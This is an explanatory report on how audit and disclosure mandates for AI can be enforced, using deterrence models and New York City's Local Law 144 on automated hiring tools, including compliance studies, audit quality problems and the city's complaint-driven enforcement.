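# How to enforce audit and disclosure laws for AI

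## What audit and disclosure mandates require and how they can be enforced

An audit mandate is a legal duty to have a system examined, usually by someone outside the organisation that makes or uses it. A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish information or to give it to affected people or a regulator. Governments have long imposed such duties for company accounts, industrial pollution and packaged food. They have recently extended them to algorithmic systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and to companies that develop large AI models. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify applicants.

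*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels at which disclosure may be required. An institution may have to list all the ways it uses AI. The maker or user of one system may have to describe that system's training data or performance. Or a person may have to be told that software produced a particular prediction, and perhaps why. The paper uses "disclosure" for information that goes to the public and "registration" for information that goes to the government, but in both cases somebody has to check that the information arrives and is true. The agency needs technical staff to know what to ask for, and a good deal of money to verify the answers. These needs are easy to overlook when a legislature weighs the cost of a disclosure law, because the firm collects and publishes the information.

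### Three kinds of failure

Firms sometimes produce no audit or disclosure at all, even under well-established duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence of low compliance with the mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. If an algorithm law covers only some software, a missing report may mean either that the firm is breaking the law or that the law does not apply to it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York's law, introduced the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders find no required disclosure but cannot tell whether the law applied.

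A firm can also satisfy the letter of a mandate with a poor audit or an inaccurate disclosure. Food labels have had this problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products in random samples from 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content, and that federal agencies nonetheless gave up verifying labels by random sampling. For audits, New York's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this gap as typical of AI auditing. The auditor's discretion matters more when the firm under audit pays the auditor. Industry professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) saw that payment as a conflict of interest, described bonuses that depended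 on certification, and expected companies to do only the legal minimum. The interviews record the perceptions of people close to the work and don't measure how bad the audits are.

Finally, a sound audit or disclosure may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Readers may not understand it or may have no better product to switch to, and firms may adjust the paperwork without changing the practice. For example, after US rules made sesame a labelled allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. The statute can also be at fault. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised New York's law for making companies publish audit results without making them stop using biased tools. More inspectors would not fix that, because an agency can punish companies only for breaking duties the law imposes.

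How much enforcement adds also depends on who reads the disclosure. Guha and colleagues contrast two studies of financial reporting. One found that the benefits of mandatory disclosure were concentrated in places that had strengthened enforcement at the same time. The other, on hedge funds, found benefits among sophisticated investors even without regulatory enforcement. The first study is probably the better guide to most algorithm laws, because a job applicant reading a table of selection rates has little in common with a hedge fund investor.

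### The deterrence model

The standard economic account of why people break rules comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. A firm that ignores a mandate saves the cost of complying and runs the risk of a penalty. On this account it complies when

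C < p × F

Here C is the yearly cost of complying, including the auditor's fee and staff time. The detection probability, p, is the chance that an enforcer finds and penalises the violation that year. F is the size of the penalty.

Audit and disclosure laws add a second cost, because the document that a firm publishes may help someone to sue it. Plaintiffs who accused Navy Federal Credit Union of racial discrimination in mortgage lending in 2023 cited research built on data that federal law makes lenders report, as Chien, Zink and Chen describe in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025). Let L stand for the rise in a firm's expected legal costs under other laws, such as discrimination or copyright law, that results from disclosing. The condition becomes

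C + L < p × F

Invented figures show how much L can matter. Suppose an audit costs $40,000 a year and the penalty for not having one is $500,000. If the probability of detection is 2%, the expected penalty is $10,000, and a firm that cares only about money ignores the law. At 10%, the expected penalty is $50,000, so the firm complies, provided that disclosure carries no legal risk. Now suppose the firm's software strongly favours one group, and publishing the audit adds five percentage points to the chance of a $2 million lawsuit. L is then $100,000 and the total cost of complying is $140,000, so the firm complies only if the probability of detection exceeds 28%. At 10%, it would withhold the report even if it had already paid for the audit, because publishing would cost it $100,000 and the expected penalty is only $50,000.

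Moderate enforcement therefore brings in the firms with clean results and misses the ones the law was meant to expose. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes researchers on New York's law who thought employers were more likely to post favourable audits than damaging ones, and who suggested that lawyers might advise a company that non-compliance was "less risky than providing evidence for such litigation". Shen and colleagues expect the same calculation from AI developers whose training data could expose them to copyright or privacy claims. A legislature could reduce this legal risk with a safe harbour, a rule that shields a firm from liability for what it discloses. But the threat of a lawsuit is also one of the few things that would push a firm to fix a biased system once an audit has revealed the bias, so a generous safe harbour could lead more firms to publish audits without leading them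 to fix their systems.

In the formula, raising the penalty deters as well as raising the chance of detection. A $5 million fine at 1% deters a risk-neutral firm exactly as much as a $500,000 fine at 10%, and it costs the state less because it needs fewer inspectors. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economic theory, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) state that when the probability of detection is fixed, the fine should equal the harm divided by that probability. At 2%, the fine would be fifty times the harm. Few legislatures would go that far. Polinsky and Shavell note that people regard very high sanctions for minor harms as unfair, and that a fine cannot take more than the offender has. Becker also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of conviction affects offending more than changing the punishment, though he found no theory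 that explained it.

Deterrence depends on what firms believe p to be. If an agency doubles its inspections and firms don't notice for two years, the extra inspections deter nobody during that time. Polinsky and Shavell show that errors also weaken deterrence, since clearing some violators lowers the expected cost of breaking the law and penalising some compliant firms lowers the reward for obeying it. A law with a vague scope makes both errors more likely. The model also covers only firms that weigh the cost of complying against the cost of not complying. An employer that has never heard of the law isn't doing this, and a letter may do more than a fine to make it comply.

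### Why an undisclosed algorithm is hard to detect

For many older duties, the probability of detecting a violation, p, is high almost by default. When a listed company files its accounts late, the regulator knows who had to file and by what date, and can see from a register that the filing is missing. Anyone in the street can see black smoke from a chimney. By contrast, a rejected job applicant cannot tell from the rejection letter whether software scored the application or a person read it. Chien and colleagues point out that people cannot challenge discriminatory practices that they do not know exist.

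When a firm withholds a notice that the law requires, the applicant, who is the most likely person to complain, does not learn that there is anything to complain about. The firms that disclose least are therefore the least likely to be detected.

Knowing that a firm uses an algorithm may still not be enough to tell whether it is complying with the law. *Null Compliance* explains that under New York's rules, two employers could use identical software and only one of them fall under the law, depending on how much weight each gives to the score, which nobody outside the company can see. Applicants also can't detect bias from their own outcomes alone, because that requires comparing rates across groups. It is even harder for outsiders to test whether a disclosure is accurate. Shen and colleagues note that nobody can tell from querying a finished AI model whether its developer obtained people's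 consent before training on their data.

Polinsky and Shavell argue that the choice between private and public enforcement depends mainly on who has the relevant information. Private suits use what victims know about who harmed them, but if victims don't know, society may have to pay for investigators. Investigators seem to be needed when algorithms are hidden, although insiders often know things that neither victims nor inspectors do.

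### The enforcement designs

Complaint-driven enforcement costs the state the least. The agency acts mainly when someone reports a violation, so affected people, competitors or journalists have to find violations at their own expense. The agency pays for the follow-up and decides the sanction, usually subject to appeal. New York chose this design for Local Law 144. It works tolerably well when the people who object to violations can see them, but they can't see violations involving an undisclosed algorithm.

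In agency-initiated inspection, the regulator decides which firms to check, either at random or by targeting. Its staff look for violations, taxpayers or industry fees fund the search, and the regulator normally sets the sanction within legal limits. The EU's AI Act gives authorities wide investigative powers of this kind, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Targeting tends to find more violations per visit, but random selection gives every violator some chance of being caught and lets the regulator estimate how many firms comply overall, which it can't do from complaints. One visit can also uncover several kinds of violation, which lowers the cost of searching for each. The obstacle is limited capacity, especially the shortage of technical expertise in government.

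A private right of action lets individuals sue violators. The victim or the victim's lawyer finds the violation and pays for the search, often hoping to recover the cost from a settlement, and a court decides the outcome. Whether anyone sues depends on the availability of class actions, which join many small claims into a single case, and statutory damages, which are set by law for each violation and payable without proof of the size of the loss. Without statutory damages, a plaintiff may struggle to show what loss a missing notice caused. Plaintiffs, unlike complainants, can demand internal documents, but someone must first suspect enough to sue.

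A bounty is a payment, often a share of the penalty, to a person whose information leads to enforcement. The recipient may be a member of the public who saw the violation, or a whistleblower, meaning an insider such as an employee or contractor who reports wrongdoing. The informant finds the violation and bears the initial expense and risk, which for an insider can include losing a career. If the case succeeds and the award comes out of the penalty, the violator ends up paying for the search. The agency usually decides both the sanction and the award. Insiders are the more promising informants about hidden algorithms, since engineers and compliance staff know which systems are running. Bounties also attract bad reports. Polinsky and Shavell argue that high rewards for reporting violations strengthen enforcement officers' temptation to frame the innocent.

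Oversight of auditors addresses poor audits, but not firms that never hire an auditor. A public body inspects the auditor's work or orders a back-check, a second, independent measurement that tests whether the auditor reported truthfully. The public budget or a levy on auditors or their clients may fund this work. If the body's inspectors find a violation, the body decides on a sanction against the auditor, such as a fine or a ban. By Becker's logic, an auditor has reason to report honestly when the business it would lose by doing so is worth less than the chance of a back-check times the loss it would suffer if caught.

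An enforcement pyramid is a sequence of responses to a violation that has already been found, starting with persuasion and moving to heavier sanctions if the violator does not comply. Finding the violation, and the cost of doing so, depends on the detection method used alongside the pyramid. The agency decides when to escalate, though the heaviest sanctions sometimes need a court's approval. The AI Act's measures could form such a pyramid, since *Regulating AI Agents* lists warnings, corrective action, fines and withdrawal from the market among them. The agency can also respond more lightly to firms that report themselves. In Polinsky and Shavell's version, it sets the fine for self-reporting just below the expected fine, p × F, so that reporting is cheaper for the firm and deterrence hardly falls. With the invented figures above and a 10% chance of detection, the reduced fine would be a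 little under $50,000. At 2% it would have to be under $10,000, because firms that are less likely to be caught have less to gain from reporting themselves.

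## New York City's hiring audit law: how many employers complied

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. More than three years later, nobody can say what share of employers comply, mainly because of how the law defines the software it covers.

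### What the law requires

The law applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, describes an AEDT as a tool that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, helps an employer make employment decisions, and substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Screening counts as an employment decision, so the law can cover software that only cuts a thousand applications to fifty. It doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because they haven't yet applied for a specific job. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city.

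Before using an AEDT, and every year afterwards, the employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias. It must publish a summary on the employment section of its website, or link to one there. The summary has to give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each sex and race category, the results for each category, and the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown. At least ten business days before using the AEDT, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough for job applicants.

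An auditor is not independent if it works for the employer or the vendor, has a significant financial interest in either, or helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. DCWP doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, and the firm that needs the audit still pays for it.

The law places no duties on vendors, although most employers lease their software. *Null Compliance* explains that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) points out that a vendor can cite trade secrets and decline to take part in an audit, which leaves the employer answerable for software it cannot inspect.

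Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation is counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant, so the total fine for ignoring it is unclear.

The law also sets no limit on bias. An employer whose tool advances women at half the rate of men meets its audit duty once it publishes that figure. DCWP reminds employers in its guidance that federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, but it doesn't enforce those laws and refers any discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

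### The impact ratio

The central number in every audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

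The 0.8 ratio matters because of the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines from 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the example is exactly at that threshold, and if 39 of them had advanced, it would be 0.78. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio can lead to an investigation but doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out a violation. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratio but doesn't mention the threshold.

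For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the audit calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cut-offs, which are often far from the median. In a hypothetical case where 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of them are men, then 6% of women and 14% of men get interviews, a ratio of about 0.43 that the published audit would not show.

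### What searchers found on employers' websites

*Null Compliance* examined 391 employers four months after enforcement began and found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Of the 267 employers that had jobs open in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The study trained 155 Cornell University students to search as a determined job seeker would. They spent up to half an hour per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and the researchers checked what they found.

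The 5% figure depends on how the students searched and which employers they checked. They didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample was built around firms that hire Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs, and warehouses or restaurants may behave differently. The figure may also be too high. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list of 511, which included employers they had added from a pilot search. That search had already found 14 employers with published audits. If all 14 were on the list, about 11 would have ended up in the sample, accounting for more than half of the audits found. Some may have belonged on the list anyway as Cornell recruiters, but the rate among employers chosen without knowing whether they had published audits could be closer to 2%.

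The documents were hard to find, even for people who knew what to look for. Students who failed to find an audit clicked through an average of 19 pages. Employers put the documents in website footers, in FAQs, or among privacy notices and diversity statements. One published a bias audit under a long disclaimer that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). Others posted what looked like a notice but told applicants that the company did not rely solely on such tools, which does not by itself exempt an employer from the law.

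### Null compliance

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered, a situation called null compliance, so we can't conclude that 95% of them broke it. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) comes close to that conclusion by calling the 391 "covered employers".

The uncertainty comes from the word "substantially". Under DCWP's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion only if the employer does one of the following with its score, ranking or label:

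- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

The law applies if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and an interview and references 30% each, but not if all three count equally. Consumer Reports notes that in the equal-weight case, it isn't clear how anyone would find out if the hiring manager in practice looked mainly at the software's score.

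*Null Compliance* lists seven situations that could explain a missing document. They differ considerably under DCWP's rules, which the table applies to each.

| What may be happening | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no AEDT | No |
| It uses one and doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It uses hiring software and has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it has decided wrongly |
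| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for, or waiting on, an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit and withholds it to manage legal risk | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post instead of putting it online | No, though the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rules call for "clear and conspicuous" publication of the audit |

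When the researchers wrote to employers to check their findings, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said that it used AEDTs elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. The replies are too few to represent all the employers, but they suggest that employers usually respond to the law by deciding that it doesn't cover them, and that not every employer for which the students found no audit was hiding something.

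Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then declined to post it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit showing impact ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have removed the audit because it stopped using the tool.

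### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours trying to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one position as one audit. Papers from 2026 still rely on this count and the Cornell one. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The gap between these figures is limited evidence of noncompliance, because much of that software may do nothing that the law covers, and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

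The search took so long because DCWP keeps no public repository of audits. Employers and auditors also tended to post each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results unless somebody had saved a copy. Of the 25 reports the team found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a 2024 report. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers skipped the yearly audit or stopped using the tool.

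A published audit may also reveal little about the employer that publishes it. The rules let several employers pool their data on the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit that contains none of its own data. Four employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to reuse results from the same analyses. When data is pooled this way, a reader usually cannot tell how one employer's use of the tool affects applicants. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), an account by practitioners, adds that the population breakdowns in some published audits suggest data from outside New York City.

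If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In others, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. In a large enough sample, random scores will show almost no difference between groups, whatever the real tool does, so an audit based on them can satisfy the law while providing almost no evidence about the tool.

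Missing demographic data is a much more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with unknown details than known ones. The rules bar auditors from inferring the missing details with software. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the gaps could move the results. For any group, the true selection rate must lie within these limits:

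selected / (known + missing) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (known + missing)

The lower limit assumes that everyone with missing details belonged to the group and was rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belonged to it and were selected. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women. If there were also 20 applicants of unknown sex, the women's true rate could be as low as 40 / 120, or 0.33, and as high as 60 / 120, or 0.5. Against the men's rate of 0.5, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1, but the published figure would be 0.8.

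By this method, 70% of the impact ratios reported in the real audits could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If they are split among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the share falls to 28%. In the example, ten of the 20 unknown applicants would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be about 0.73. Many of the audits therefore can't rule out bias, though these limits don't show that the tools are biased.

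An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that the Cornell students found, this exception removed a fifth of the impact ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups. The exception has a statistical justification, because a ratio based on a handful of people is mostly noise, but it leaves some applicants with no information about their group.

The published results only partly support the theory that employers publish only flattering audits. In the 2023 sample, just nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, even though people in the audit industry told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule. That fits the theory. But in the larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens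 of ratios, and none of the low ones in the larger collection came from comparing men with women alone. Many employers and vendors evidently published numbers that a plaintiff's lawyer could use, so although fear of lawsuits probably keeps some audits off the web, it can't fully explain the low count.

### Tools that pass in aggregate

Two studies from 2026 suggest that even a complete and honest audit could miss discrimination, because the law lets auditors average results across very different jobs.

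*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of about 0.90. The ratios for every other racial group were also above 0.8. The paper also tests each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. On that test, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 14.7%.

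In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, explains that if a model selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, the averages across jobs look balanced. Federal guidelines call for measuring adverse impact job by job for this reason. DCWP's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled and job-by-job results, and its worked example seems to merge all of a vendor's data into one table.

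The pymetrics data predate enforcement of Local Law 144 and are not an audit under it. Only about 40% of the applicants gave their race, and the study could not test whether the games predict job performance, which would matter in court. But these limits don't affect the central result, which is arithmetic. Pooling data across positions, as New York's rules allow, can hide large differences between them.

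Galdón-Clavell found a similar pattern at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff use commercial software to search for candidates and draw up shortlists. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. For mid-salary jobs, however, the agency shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men, a ratio of 0.786, and for full-time jobs the ratio was 0.758. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found no discrimination. This is slightly overstated, because New York's law covers screening as well as final hiring, so an auditor there might have examined the shortlists. A system in which staff choose every shortlist also might not count as an AEDT. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a firm that carries out the broader kind of audit the paper recommends. Still, New York's rules would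 not have required the auditor to separate full-time jobs from part-time ones.

### The employer's calculation

The penalties look high enough to make most employers buy an audit. If DCWP counted one violation a day for a year at the top rate of $1,500, the penalty would be $547,500, which *Null Compliance* gives as the theoretical maximum. This is F in the deterrence condition, C + L < p × F. If an audit cost $20,000 (C), a figure chosen purely for illustration, and publishing it carried no legal risk (L = 0), the break-even detection probability (p) would be 20,000 / 547,500, or about 3.7%. If publishing added a hypothetical $100,000 in expected legal costs, the break-even probability would rise to 120,000 / 547,500, or about 22%.

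These are the figures most favourable to the law. The next table keeps the same two illustrative costs and changes the penalty.

| Penalty | Total | Break-even, audit cost only | Break-even, with legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 a day for a year | $547,500 | 3.7% | 22% |
| $500 a day for a year | $182,500 | 11% | 66% |
| $1,500 a day for 30 days | $45,000 | 44% | None: the cost exceeds the penalty |

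In the last row, an employer with a damaging audit would be better off withholding it, even if certain to be caught. The length of the violation that DCWP can prove therefore matters as much as the daily rate. Total penalties would be far higher if the city counted each applicant as a separate violation, but the law is unclear on whether it can.

Null compliance also lowers the detection probability, p. To penalise an employer, DCWP must notice that an audit is missing and then show that the software's score outweighed every other factor, or met another part of the test. If it investigated 30% of the employers without audits and could prove coverage in half of those cases, p would be 15%. That would be enough to persuade an employer with a clean tool to comply, but not one with $100,000 of legal exposure. In practice, employers had little reason to expect p to be even that high. Gerchick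 and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote, and the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may now be changing, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells employers to expect DCWP to be more aggressive under its new commissioner.

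The legal exposure, L, falls mainly on the employer. Bana told Dunham that it "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". Federal policy may soon reduce it. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive part of the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the agency expected to take final action in November, effective January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If federal investigators lose interest in impact ratios, publishing a bad one becomes less risky, and more employers might publish theirs. The effect is probably modest, because applicants can still sue and the city's own discrimination law is unaffected. The EEOC (2026) has separately proposed ending the EEO-1 workforce report, which could cause the city a more practical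 problem because its rules define the race and sex categories in a bias audit by reference to that report.

An employer can also give the software's score the same weight as the interview, and then it owes no audit or notice. This is cheaper than publishing an audit or breaking the law. If p rose sharply, some employers would presumably do this instead of hiring an auditor. Applicants might benefit if recruiters really did rely less on the score, but no outsider could check. *Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants from their data, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would have employers register an audit with the agency before they start using a tool. With both changes, an inspector who had a vendor's client list could compare it with the register, and a missing entry would be strong evidence of a violation.

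## New York City's hiring audit law: how complaints were handled

DCWP has enforced Local Law 144 mainly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring software in that period, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's article on the audit.

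One complaint a year gives employers little reason to fear a penalty. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, an employer with a clean tool gains from buying an audit only if the probability of detection is above about 3.7%. Even if every complaint led to a penalty, one complaint a year would keep the probability below that level if 28 or more employers were breaking the law.

### What an applicant has to know

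Before complaining, an applicant has to learn that the employer used software. The law requires a notice saying so, but the Cornell students in *Null Compliance* often failed to find one after clicking through an average of 17 pages. Applicants who live outside the city have no right to a notice, even if the job is in Manhattan.

The applicant must also know that the law exists. In May 2023, DCWP held roundtables for employers, for civil and worker rights advocates, and for the audit industry. Its public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists no later ones. The Comptroller's auditors found that the department had done very little outreach, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt's account for the consulting firm DCI.

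Even people who know about the law may have little reason to use it. Someone who thinks software rejected them because of their race has a serious grievance, but DCWP passes discrimination claims to the Commission on Human Rights. DCWP itself can act only on a missing audit or notice, which is a much less compelling reason to complain. The law also offers complainants no reward, although the city pays people who report idling trucks.

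Finally, a complaint has to contain something that the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can investigate. DCWP asks for details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice the applicant received, and an explanation of the suspected violation. The tool's name is the hardest to supply, because even a proper notice doesn't have to include it. DCWP's example of a reportable violation is the use of a tool without notice, in which case the applicant wouldn't know the tool's name.

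### Reaching the right agency

Most people who want to complain in New York call 311, the city's general line for information and complaints. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to it about hiring software, and only three were correctly directed to DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that operators often sent callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

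Twelve calls are too few for a precise rate. If they were typical, the true share of misrouted calls could plausibly be from about 43% to 95%. Even 43% would be a poor result for a system that depends on complaints. The callers were also auditors who knew which law they were asking about, and an ordinary applicant would probably describe the problem less clearly.

Timko and Schmidt report that the online instructions were also unclear and didn't explain how to file a complaint about hiring software. The city's websites have since improved somewhat. By August 2026, DCWP's page listed the three failures that people can report (no audit, no published summary, no notice) and linked to a form that doesn't require an account. NYC311, the hotline's website, had an entry for automated employment decision tools by June 2026. Whether the audit prompted either change is unclear.

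The hotline's failures also make the number of complaints hard to interpret. The city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring software, so real complaints could have gone unrecorded too. If only a quarter were recorded, two recorded complaints would mean about eight attempts.

But a better hotline alone would not produce many more complaints, because applicants also drop out at earlier steps. As an invented example, suppose that employers break the law in handling 100,000 applications, that 5% of those applicants learn about the software, that 5% of this group know about the law, and that 5% of those try to complain. Only 12 or 13 people would try. About three of them would reach DCWP if a quarter of calls got through, and all of them would if the hotline were perfect. If half of the applicants learned about the software instead of 5%, complaints would rise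 tenfold, even with the bad hotline.

### The review of 32 companies

DCWP did examine some employers without waiting for a complaint. It reviewed 32 companies whose published audits had appeared in work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

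The 17 violations were only potential ones, because the Comptroller doesn't decide whether an employer has broken a city law. DCWP might have had good reasons to disagree about some of them, and one company could account for several. Still, a few borderline judgments can't explain the gap between 17 and DCWP's one. If all 17 were real and DCWP's single finding was among them, the department had caught about 6% of the violations in documents that were already public.

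DLA Piper reports that DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and didn't use it. The department also didn't consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which could have supplied technical expertise. Reading a bias audit critically takes some statistical training. An untrained reader can confirm that a table of impact ratios exists, but may not notice if the auditor calculated the ratios from random test scores.

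Timko and Schmidt also fault DCWP for not routinely checking whether employers had renewed their yearly audits, and for not following up after its rare enforcement actions to see whether employers had fixed the problem. They write that "many complaints" went unresolved or received inadequate review, which seems inconsistent with a total of two complaints. The auditors had looked at call-centre inquiries as well as formal complaints, so the phrase may cover both.

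All 32 companies had published an audit, so better staff work on this sample would have improved the quality of published audits but could not have helped find employers that had published none.

### DCWP's reply

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer filing instructions, staff training, and records that follow a complaint from intake to enforcement. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor the yearly audit requirement, and investigate through interviews, tool demonstrations, and reviews of system documents.

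The department declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might look at some of them.

The claim about non-compliance is weak. A low number of complaints is evidence of compliance only if violations usually lead to complaints, and DCWP turned down research that might have shown whether they do. Its other evidence came from employers that had already published an audit. Some evidence does support the claim. Most of the employers that replied to the Cornell researchers said the law didn't apply to them. The employment lawyer Michael Schulman also reported, in Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, that some employers had given up AI in hiring because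 of the law, even though the city hadn't taken any enforcement action yet. An employer that stops using the software is complying. But these anecdotes and unverified replies can't establish how common violations are.

The argument about resources is stronger. A department with too few investigators has good reason to put cases about unpaid sick leave first, because they can get workers money, while a successful case under Local Law 144 may only lead an employer to post a table of impact ratios on its careers page. But some of the checks that DCWP neglected would have taken little work. Each published audit has a date, so an employee could track the dates in a spreadsheet and check each company again a year later. The Comptroller's auditors looked for companies that sell or use hiring software by searching recent federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC),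 the national consumer protection agency. DCWP had not followed up leads of this kind.

### Whether complaints track violations

DCWP's other work suggests that the volume of enforcement depends a good deal on whether workers can see violations. DCWP's *Worker Protection Data 2025* reports that the department closed 471 investigations that year. Of these, 288 involved the law on protected time off, 101 scheduling rules and 83 protections for delivery workers, with some investigations covering more than one law. Workers can report these violations because they know when an employer has refused a sick day or changed a shift without warning. The figures therefore do not show that sick-leave violations are more common than missing bias audits.

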